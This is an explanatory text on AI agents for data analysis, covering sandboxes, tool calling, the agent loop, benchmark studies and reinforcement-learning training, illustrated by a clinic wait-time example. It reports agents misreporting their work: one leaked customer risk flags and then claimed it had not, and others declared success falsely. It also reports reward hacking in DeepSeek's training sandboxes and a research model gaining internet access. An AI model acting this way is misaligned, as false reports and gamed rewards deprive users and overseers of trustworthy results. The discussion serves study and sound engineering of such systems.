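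You can't always tell the type of sandbox from a product's name, because companies also use the word "container" for environments with one of the stronger layers underneath. The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copies a user's code to a virtual machine, according to InfoQ (2025). For the clinic, the choice affects how safe the patients' data is from other customers' code. The average would be 57.2 in all three.

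### Limits on network, files, memory and time

A sandboxed program can still do damage if it has an internet connection, for example by sending the clinic's file to a stranger or downloading harmful software. Anthropic's code tool therefore has no internet access, so the model can't install missing libraries and has to use the ones already there. OpenAI's *Containers* lets developers either turn the network off or list the domains that the code may contact. A list is more flexible, but code can still send data to any listed site that accepts uploads.

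Claude Code on the web needs some access to GitHub, a service that stores code, so that it can save users' changes there. According to InfoQ, the sandbox holds only a limited credential that would not work anywhere else. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that the change goes to the permitted branch of the project, and only then adds the real GitHub credential. Network access is also a concern during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused work on its most capable models that autumn after a research model gained limited internet access.

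The sandbox restricts the code to files in its own workspace. Anthropic's tool provides 5 GiB of disk space, 5 GiB of memory and one processor. OpenAI offers between 1 GB and 64 GB of memory. A file with 1,200 visits needs almost none of this, but ten years of a hospital network's records might not fit. The model can process those records in pieces or use a sample. If it uses a sample, the agent has to tell the user, because that changes what the result means.

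Time limits stop code that would otherwise run forever. Anthropic's tool allows 90 seconds for each piece of Python code run in a session that keeps its variables. The latest version includes this limit in the tool's description so the model can split up long calculations in advance.

### Code that calls other tools

Code can also replace the structured JSON messages that models usually write to call tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this approach CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, and gave the model each tool as a Python function. If a model needs to look up 20 prices using JSON, it writes a call and waits for the result for each price, unless it sends several calls together. With CodeAct, it can write a loop that looks up all 20 and prints the lowest.

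Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually required several tools. Each model had up to ten turns and saw no worked examples. The best, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it wrote its tool calls as code, 53.7% when it wrote them as plain text and 52.4% when it wrote them as JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, an average of 5.5 compared with 7.7 for text and 7.6 for JSON.

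Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. Anthropic's small Claude Instant did better with JSON, scoring 31.7% against 20.7% with code. Most of the open models failed nearly every task in any format, so their results are little help in judging which format is better. On simpler tasks that needed one call, code was about as good as the alternatives or somewhat better for most models. That fits the explanation that code helps mainly by combining calls. These models are now old, and companies have trained newer ones extensively on JSON calls, so the gap may be different today.

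Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a commercial version of the idea. The developer marks which tools the code may call, and Claude writes a script that uses them as Python functions. The script runs in the sandbox. At each tool call, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result, then continues. Claude receives only what the script prints at the end.

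Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, over 2,000 expense items enter the context window and the model has to add them up. If the model writes a script to do this instead, it receives only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. With scripts, average token use on a set of complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

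How much programmatic calling saves depends on the task. In a project-management test with 75 tools, it cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. In simulated customer service, where the model made just one or two calls per turn, it left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%. Developers also lose some control, because Anthropic's strict mode, which makes calls follow their schemas, does not work with tools called from code.

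Hiding the intermediate results has a less obvious drawback for data analysis. A person adding up a column by hand notices a strange entry, and a model reading the rows might too, but a script that only sums the column includes the entry without flagging it. Anthropic advises against programmatic calling when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results. The second clinic's script had the same weakness even though it called no other tools, because it reduced 1,200 waits to two averages before the model saw any of them.

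### What a sandbox does not protect against

A sandbox restricts what code can reach, so it would stop `waits.py` from deleting files on the host. The script could still calculate a misleading average, because that is a permitted operation and the sandbox cannot check whether the result answers the manager's question.

A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing data it needs for its work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of this risk by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and publishing reports. No one tried to hack the agents, but the files and databases contained some information the agents should not pass on, such as passwords or private notes about customers.

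The test covered three models, which the institutes did not name. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. Another model simulated the user and graded the runs against a checklist of specific questions. One part of the checklist covered whether the agent did the task correctly, and the other whether it handled the data properly.

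The agents met most of the individual criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Agents often completed the task or protected the data, but not both. In one task, a customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which company rules kept secret. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model broke no safety rule and was slightly less accurate.

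Agents sometimes broke rules they knew. In a refund case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags to the customer. It then included the flags in its message to the customer and later reported that it had not revealed them. Someone who checked only the agent's summary would have missed the leak.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On the same six tasks, the strongest model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of Korea's, even though the institutes had agreed on the scenarios and criteria. The researchers checked the automatic grading by hand for a tenth of the runs. None of the tasks was mainly a statistical analysis, but an agent analysing sensitive records is in the same basic situation, because it has permission to read the data and must decide what to include in its answer.

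If clinic2.csv also had a column of patients' names and the manager asked for a chart of the ten longest waits to show at a staff meeting, a script could label each bar with a name. The sandbox would return the chart like any other file. The clinic could prevent this leak by deleting the names before uploading the file, since the question about average waits doesn't require them.

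## The agent loop: acting, reading the result and acting again

To find the mistake behind the second clinic's average of 57.2 minutes, the model has to receive that result, run more code and receive the next result. The scaffold makes this possible by calling the model repeatedly.

### The loop in pseudocode

Most agents run some version of this loop:

```
history = [instructions, tool schemas, user's question]
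repeat:
    context = assemble(history)
    reply = model(context)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply to the user
    for each call in reply:
        result = execute(call)
        append result to history
    if the run has reached a limit on turns, cost or time:
        stop and report the limit
```

The history starts with the instructions, the tool schemas and the question. `assemble` turns it into the text the model will read, which at first means copying everything. Once the history gets too long for the context window, `assemble` has to shorten it.

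`model(context)` is a single request, and the reply can contain ordinary text, tool calls or both. `execute` runs each call, usually in a sandbox, or refuses it. Error messages and refusals go into the history like any other result, so the model can respond to them on the next pass.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, and it does not check whether the answer is right. The last two lines stop runs that would otherwise go on too long. The full record of messages, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

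### ReAct: reasoning between actions

WebGPT worked in a loop in 2021, choosing a browser command, reading the new page and choosing again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning between the actions, and many later agents have followed this pattern.

At step *t*, the model has a context *c*<sub>*t*</sub> containing everything it has done and observed so far. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a set *A*, such as searches and clicks. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An action from *L* is a "thought". It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, so its only effect is to extend the context:

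*c*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*c*<sub>*t*</sub>, thought).

The model can use a thought to divide up the task, pick out the important part of a result or change its plan.

Yao and colleagues tested this with PaLM, a large Google model. For the main tests, they put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model further. For questions about facts, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page or finish with an answer. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The best scores, 64.6% on FEVER and 35.1% on HotpotQA, came from starting with one method and switching to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

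The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA trajectories. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it used ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

Thoughts helped more on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for acting alone. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting alone and 59.6% for human experts.

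It is less clear why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the prompt's examples resemble the task, rather than to the interleaved reasoning. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. This weakens the case for including the reasoning, but it isn't evidence against the loop, because the acting-only agent in Yao and colleagues' tests also received the result of every action. Today's agents depend much less on such examples because their models have been trained to use tools.

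### SWE-agent: the same model with a better interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and changed the commands it could use and the format of the results it received. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems reported in popular Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% using an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% using SWE-agent's interface.

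The interface had a few simple commands for finding, viewing and editing files. The viewer showed up to 100 lines at a time. If a search found more than 50 results, the interface showed none of them and displayed a message telling the agent to narrow the query. After an edit, the agent immediately saw the changed lines. If an edit broke Python's syntax, the interface discarded it and returned an error message.

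Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (full SWE-agent) | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |

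A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Still, the pattern is consistent with how models read. An agent that received search results one by one tended to go through all of them, using up its budget, and did worse than an agent with no search commands. Keeping every earlier result in full also seemed to lower performance, although it gave the model more information. SWE-agent normally shortened all but the last five results to one line each.

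In data analysis, then, the format of a result can determine whether a model notices a problem. If the second clinic's script had also returned the longest wait, the first result would have shown the mistake.

### How Codex and Claude Code run the loop

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, the counterpart of Anthropic's Claude Code. Both can also analyse data, because they can write files and run commands.

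*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex assembles its prompt. The instructions and tool definitions come first, followed by the sandbox's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. When the model writes a tool call, Codex runs it and adds the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the end of the prompt. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question.

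Resending the whole history gets expensive. If every pass adds *k* tokens, *N* passes send a total of

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *kN*(*N* + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per pass, 100 passes send 5.05 million tokens, even though the final history has only 100,000. OpenAI's servers avoid most of the repeated computation by caching the work for any part at the start of the prompt that has not changed. Codex therefore adds new information at the end instead of editing earlier messages. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, so the start of the prompt changed and the cache was useless.

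Claude Code works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, acting and verifying results, though these phases overlap. The user can stop the agent at any time or type a correction, which the model reads once the current tool calls finish. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the software can run several calls at once if they only read files, but runs calls that change files one at a time. If the user's settings block a call, the model receives a rejection message and usually tries a different approach.

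### The second clinic, continued

Suppose that this time the model finds the 15-minute rise suspicious and writes another call instead of an answer. The trajectory could look like this:

| Pass | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs `waits.py` | Averages of 42.0 before and 57.2 after, with 600 visits each |
| 2 | Prints the longest wait in each period | 118 minutes before, 999 after |
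| 3 | Lists all waits over 118 minutes | 12 visits, all after the change and all exactly 999 |
| 4 | Asks the manager what 999 means | The new system enters 999 for "not recorded" |
| 5 | Removes the 12 visits and recalculates | Averages of 42.0 before and 38.0 after, with 600 and 588 visits |
| 6 | Reports that the average wait fell by 4.0 minutes | |

The corrected average accounts for the wrong one exactly:

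(588 × 38.0 + 12 × 999) / 600 = 57.2.

Just 2% of the later visits had turned a fall into a large rise. Removing them is also fairly safe, because those 12 patients would have had to wait 238 minutes on average, about twice the longest recorded wait, to bring the later average back up to 42.0. As with the first clinic, the file can't show whether the new booking system caused the change.

The loop allowed the agent to check the maximum but did not require it to. The agent could have given "the average wait rose to 57.2 minutes" as its final answer. The manager's warning about false zeros even pointed it to the wrong problem.

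### Errors over many steps

A long analysis can fail because of one bad step. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all *n* steps must be correct, the whole analysis is correct with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The loop improves the odds by giving the agent a chance to repair mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the total becomes

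0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90.

This calculation shows why repair matters, but it assumes that steps are independent, and real steps aren't. In Yang and colleagues' trajectories, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding. After one failed edit, the chance fell to 57.2%. Failed edits may confuse the model, or they may be more common in difficult files. Either way, multiplying average success rates would give the wrong answer for a run in which a step has already failed.

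Agents don't repair all kinds of error equally well either. A wrong column name produces an error message, while a code such as 999 does not. Suppose half of all errors are silent and the agent repairs every error except those. It still repairs half of its mistakes, but the probability of a correct analysis is only 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.61. Making the agent better at responding to error messages can't raise that probability.

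Dependence between steps can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. If an agent misunderstands a column, 20 later steps may all be wrong for that one reason, and correcting the misunderstanding fixes them all. Some steps, such as choosing a chart's colours, also don't affect the conclusion.

### Plans, summaries and notes

On long tasks, the model also has to keep track of what it has done and what remains. Codex has a tool, `update_plan`, that the model uses to write and revise a list of steps. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the files and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The user can correct the plan before the agent carries it out.

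Written to-do lists may be becoming less important. Anthropic gives Claude Code's task-list tools by default only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models can track multi-step work without a list. Developers can still turn the tools on, for example to show users the agent's progress.

When the context window is nearly full, both agents replace the older history with a summary, a process called compaction. In early versions of Codex, the user had to request this with a command, but Codex now does it automatically once the history passes a set length. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In the clinic's case, if the summary left out the sentence "999 means not recorded", a later script could again compute the wrong average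 without an error message.

Keeping notes in files helps prevent this. Claude Code reads a file called `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session and includes it in every request, so a rule in that file about 999 would survive compaction. The model can also save notes for later sessions in `MEMORY.md`. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that file, whichever comes first, so notes further down might not enter the context.

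### Sub-agents

An agent can give part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context window. A sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without the main conversation in its context and returns only its final response, so it might read 50 files but add only a paragraph to the main agent's history.

OpenAI's *Subagents* gives "context pollution" as one reason to delegate work to sub-agents. This happens when test logs and other intermediate output bury the useful information. Codex can also run several sub-agents in parallel and collect their results, which saves time when the parts don't depend on one another.

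As with programmatic tool calling, the main agent doesn't see the intermediate results. If a sub-agent returned only the second clinic's two averages, the main agent would have no sign of the 999s.

### When to stop

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop in an ordinary Claude Code session stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Developers who build their own agents on the same software can also limit the number of tool-use turns or the cost, though neither limit is on by default. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in regular use, since a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop running for a long time.

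The software reports how each run ended. `error_max_turns` means the agent reached its turn limit, and `success` means it finished normally. The second clinic's wrong answer would have counted as `success`. A developer can add a program that checks the result when the agent finishes, for example by rejecting an analysis that includes waits of more than 12 hours, but the developer has to think of that check in advance.

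Some agent loops can now run for hours or days. OpenAI made Codex's goal mode generally available on May 21, 2026, the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported. The user sets a milestone, and Codex keeps working until it gets there. The user can pause, resume or cancel the goal. Goal mode suits goals that software can test, such as making a program pass a set of tests. A test for whether an analysis has reached the right conclusion is harder to write.

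### Planning the whole script or debugging as you go

An agent can write a complete script in advance, or it can run one command at a time and adjust. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared agents of both kinds on 35 tasks. "Software analysis" here means examining programs, for example to find bugs. Each task required an agent to install an analysis tool, prepare a software project and run the tool on it. The run had to produce meaningful output, not just finish without an error.

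The researchers ran four agents with each of four fairly inexpensive models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recorded how often the agents declared success, averaged over three runs, and checked the results of one run by hand. These are the averages across the models:

| Agent | Way of working | Declared success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | Writes complete scripts, then revises them if they fail | 78% | 10% |
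| Mini-SWE-Agent | Runs commands and adjusts after each result | 97% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | Sets up a working environment first, then runs the task in it | 57% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | Works in four fixed stages and checks the output before stopping | 91% | 79% |

Interactive debugging did much better than whole scripts on average, but the benefit depended on the model. With GPT-5-nano, RAG-Agent and Mini-SWE-Agent both succeeded on 9% of tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, RAG-Agent succeeded on 23% and Mini-SWE-Agent on 63%. A weak model may receive a useful error message and still fail to resolve the error. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.2, RAG-Agent used all 120 permitted passes trying to build a tool without identifying that a C++ compiler was missing. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning in advance.

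Agents often stopped too early. Some installed an analysis tool, checked that it printed its version number and declared the task complete. Others ran the tool on a toy example instead of the real project. Mini-SWE-Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 declared success on every task in all three runs, but only 57% of its results in the checked run were valid. ExecutionAgent's matching averages don't show that its claims were reliable, because they hide differences between models.

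Bouzenia and colleagues designed AnalysisAgent after seeing these problems. They also built the test, which may have favoured it. In runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, they removed the agent's main features one at a time. Verified success fell from 89% to 69% without the final check, in which a model, called separately, compares the evidence with an example of proper output. It fell to 60% without the fixed stages and to 51% when the model received the complete logs. AnalysisAgent normally kept the first and last 1,000 characters of a log and any lines between them that matched one of 70 known failure patterns. The complete logs fitted in the context window, but they made the important error messages hard to find.

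Failed runs took 2.77 times as many passes as successful ones. In a third of the failed runs, the agent hit at least three compilation errors in a row without resolving them. This resembles the repetition in ReAct's failures four years earlier, although these agents were attempting much harder tasks.

### What developers report when agents fail

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examines failures that developers described publicly on GitHub. It identifies 1,196 separate failure episodes in 467 issues and proposed code changes from 229 projects. For each episode, it records what went wrong, at what stage, and whether the main cause was the agent's behaviour or something outside it.

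Most failures (77.3%) occurred while the agent was repeatedly acting and responding to results, and only 5.9% occurred during planning. The most common type, at 26.3%, was a failure of an external tool or service. In another 14.9%, the agent misused a tool, for example by giving it the wrong argument. The researchers attributed 51.7% of episodes mainly to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions, and the rest to a mix of the two.

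The right repair for a failed tool call depends on the cause. If the model supplied a column name that doesn't exist, a clearer schema might help. If the database is offline, the developer has to fix the connection, and retrying with new arguments will only waste passes through the loop. In a small sample, Li and colleagues found 17 episodes with a visible fix. Ten were external failures, and developers had fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, and developers had fixed four of them in the agent itself.

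These percentages describe reported failures, which may not be representative of all failures. In 397 cases that the researchers took from academic papers, only 30.7% occurred during the acting stage, and planning and reasoning problems were more prominent. The GitHub search ended in August 2025, before the current models were released. Developers also usually report problems they can see, such as a crash or an endless loop. An agent that includes twelve 999s in an average causes neither a crash nor a loop, so failures like the clinic's are probably much rarer in this collection than in practice.

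## Training models to use tools over many steps

Many of the agents in the previous section had working tools but used them badly, for example by stopping too early. Developers can try to prevent this with instructions and worked examples in the prompt, as they did for the first agents, but a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still fall back on behavior it learned in training.

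ReAct agents were sensitive even to synonyms in their examples, and newer models still sometimes ignore instructions. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model reviews a data-science agent's work. At first the researchers saved each review in a file and instructed the agent to read it. The agent sometimes didn't open the file, so they began inserting the reviews directly into its messages.

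Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each token. Usually, the model first imitates recorded trajectories, then practises on tasks that software can score.

### Imitating recorded trajectories

In the imitation stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good tool use. At each point in a recorded trajectory, training makes the model more likely to produce the token that came next. WebGPT learned this way from human demonstrations. Recording human demonstrations is slow, so developers now use models to generate many of the examples. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a large pipeline for generating them.

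In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from written solutions to maths problems. They had a model replace hand calculations with short programs and their output, then discarded any solution with a wrong final answer. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths contest, from 26.7% to 40.9%.

A model trained by imitation tends to stick to the patterns in its examples. According to *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), a study of tool use in mathematics, such models often fail to adapt their strategy to the difficulty of the task. The examples may also lack the mistakes that the new model will make. If no recorded analysis contains a code such as the second clinic's 999, the model gets no practice in finding one.

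### One reinforcement-learning update

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a report on the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models. It describes a cycle of three stages: the current model attempts tasks in sandboxes, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm updates the model's parameters.

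Suppose one training task uses the second clinic's file, with a short note explaining that 999 means "not recorded". The task is to calculate how much the average wait changed, and the checker accepts only a fall of 4.0 minutes. The model makes eight attempts, each in its own sandbox. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Two exclude the 999s and get the right answer, so the checker gives them a reward of 1. The other six report a rise of 15.2 minutes and get 0.

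A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt *i*, which has reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With two successes in eight attempts, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each success and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure. The update makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely.

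Successes get larger advantages when they are rare. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure −2.65. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Useful practice tasks are therefore ones that the model solves some of the time.

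The algorithm also limits how far one group of attempts can move the model. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

min[ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε<sub>low</sub>, 1 + ε<sub>high</sub>) *A*]

to the quantity that training tries to increase. The clip function replaces values of ρ outside the two limits with the nearest limit. With ε<sub>low</sub> = 0.15 and ε<sub>high</sub> = 0.35, a token with an old probability of 0.20 in a successful attempt earns no further credit above 0.27. In a failed attempt, pushing the same token below 0.17 earns nothing more.

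A trajectory also contains tokens that the model did not write, such as error messages and printed averages. The algorithm leaves these out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Feng and colleagues do this, as do Li, Zou and Liu (2025) in *ToRL*, and both groups report that it keeps training stable. Otherwise, a successful attempt at the clinic's task would train the model to write "38.0" itself where the interpreter's output belongs. That would encourage it to invent output for code it had never run, as some early chat assistants did.

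Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If a successful attempt included a pointless chart, the update makes such charts more likely too. Over many attempts this should mostly even out, because pointless charts also appear in failures, but it adds a lot of noise when attempts are long.

### Learning to use code in mathematics

Maths problems suit this kind of training because software can compare the final answer with a known one. After the imitation stage, Feng and colleagues let their model practise with a Python interpreter. They used PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a separate estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no extra reward for code that ran.

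| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The scores are averages over 32 runs. The full method took 400 training steps, while the version without code, which had first imitated written solutions, took more than 1,000. Neither imitating code alone nor practising without code scored close to the combination. As the model learned to calculate less in words, its answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, and by the end about 98% of them contained code.

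Li, Zou and Liu trained Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on 28,740 problems, without first training them to imitate demonstrations. The models made 16 attempts per problem and could normally run one program per attempt. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. The larger model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 percentage points more than a model trained the same way without code. The contest has only 30 problems, so that gap is about four problems in a single run.

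They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run. This didn't improve the results, which they suggest may be because it pushed the model towards overly simple code. In data analysis, such a penalty could do harm, because a script can avoid error messages by skipping every row it can't read.

Reinforcement learning over many turns seems to extend what small models can do, and not just make them more consistent at tasks they could already solve with enough tries. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a task as solved if any of *K* attempts succeeds. The trained models kept their lead over the untrained ones as *K* grew, up to the largest *K* tested. This held with several training algorithms and on tasks at a real command line.

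### Millions of sandboxes

Practice on this scale takes many sandboxes. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has used its platform for models from V3.2 to V4.1. They say one unit of about 160 machines runs around 3 million sandboxes a day. A single job may request up to 32,000, and each must keep its files and running programs while the model generates its next action. Preparing the environments by hand would be impractical, so DeepSeek has agents build them.

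Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 agents in 51 million microVM sandboxes, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's summary of the company's technical report. At Amazon, training jobs request thousands of sandboxes in bursts, and cancelled requests can leave some of them running. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that spreads out the requests and cleans up afterwards.

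The time it takes to check an attempt affects which skills a model can practise. A software repair often needs only a quick set of tests. Scoring an attempt to build a predictive model takes much longer, because the software must process the data, train the model and measure its accuracy. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such practice feasible by generating artificial tasks with just 50 to 200 training examples each, which cut execution time by a factor of more than 13. The trained agents also did better on a separate test, although datasets this small can't contain every problem found in a hospital's full records.

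### Right answers from wrong methods

The checker for the clinic's task tests only the final number. Suppose that in one of the two successful attempts, the model never read the note about 999 and instead dropped every wait over two hours. In this file, that rule removes the same 12 visits, so the attempt also produces a fall of 4.0 minutes and gets the same advantage of +1.73. At a clinic where some patients do wait three hours, the rule would remove genuine waits and make the average too low, with no error message.

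An agent can also get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Huang and colleagues report that agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes sometimes looked for leftover answers in places they were not supposed to use. DeepSeek responded with tighter access controls, but Huang and colleagues say no single mechanism prevents all such behaviour. Reward hacking matters more in training than in a single analysis because rewarding a shortcut makes the agent more likely to take it again.

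*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes ToolRL, a training method that rewards a model separately for choosing the right tool, argument names and argument values. This gives the model more detailed feedback, but someone must already know the correct call, and a real analysis often has several acceptable sequences of calls.

### Grading the steps

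A model can instead grade how an agent worked. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, first tested three existing graders on data analysis. Each grader had to pick the best of several attempts at a question, and none did better than choosing the most common answer. The graders missed mistakes that produced no error message. One approved a step in which the agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The code had saved the map without an error, but the zone was missing. The graders also penalized harmless mistakes too heavily, such as a wrong column name that the agent later corrected.

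Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM, a grader with 4 billion parameters that can run its own code on the data. It scores each step 1 if the step is sound, 0.5 if it contains a correctable mistake and 0 if the mistake is fatal. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, using DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts gave the correct answer 40.9% of the time, a modest improvement on the 38.0% from taking the most common answer. Using a maths grader 18 times its size gave 29.1%. A model wrote DataPRM's training labels, and only 86 of the 100 that people checked were correct.

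To use the grader in training, the researchers combined its scores with the checker's:

total reward = (1 − β) × outcome reward + β × average step score,

with β = 0.5. Suppose four attempts at the clinic's task all give the right number. With the outcome reward alone, all four advantages are zero. Now suppose the steps average 1 in three attempts and 0.5 in the fourth, which used the two-hour cutoff. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, so the three careful attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the shortcut −1.73. The model learns to avoid the shortcut even though it gave the right answer, provided the grader recognised it.

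In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined reward scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other tests of data analysis. A model trained on outcome rewards alone scored lower on both and stopped improving after about 200 training steps.

Naik and colleagues use a grader while the agent works instead of during training. Their grader, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, follows a list of criteria, called a rubric, and runs code to check the agent's files. In one task, an agent had to sort recordings of spoken commands. A wrong file path made every recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 "unknown". The run produced no error message, but the grader found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every recording and traced the problem to the path.

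On 38 prediction contests from the website Kaggle, adding this grader raised the agent's average attempt from the 51st to the 61st percentile of the contest rankings. The grader worked without the contest scores, so the improvement shows that it found mistakes that affected the predictions. The rankings don't reflect mistakes that leave the predictions unchanged, such as a misleading explanation of the result.

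### Faraday: learning from a judge's scores

Some research tasks have no single right answer that software can check. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday using only a judge's scores. Faraday is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that plans experiments and leaves the programming to Codex, which runs a far larger OpenAI model. Each task removed one results figure from a published paper. Faraday had an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to redo the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and draw the missing figure.

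The researchers made 310 such tasks from 100 papers. Faraday trained on the 242 tasks about machine learning and was tested on the 68 about uses of AI in science. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure. The judge, Codex with GPT-5.5, had ten minutes to examine Faraday's files and could rerun its code. It scored how well the new figure matched the original, whether the new figure supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent had cheated.

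The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO that compared each of eight attempts with the average of the other seven. The judge also estimated how much each turn had contributed, so that decisive turns got more credit than routine ones. When the researchers removed this weighting late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

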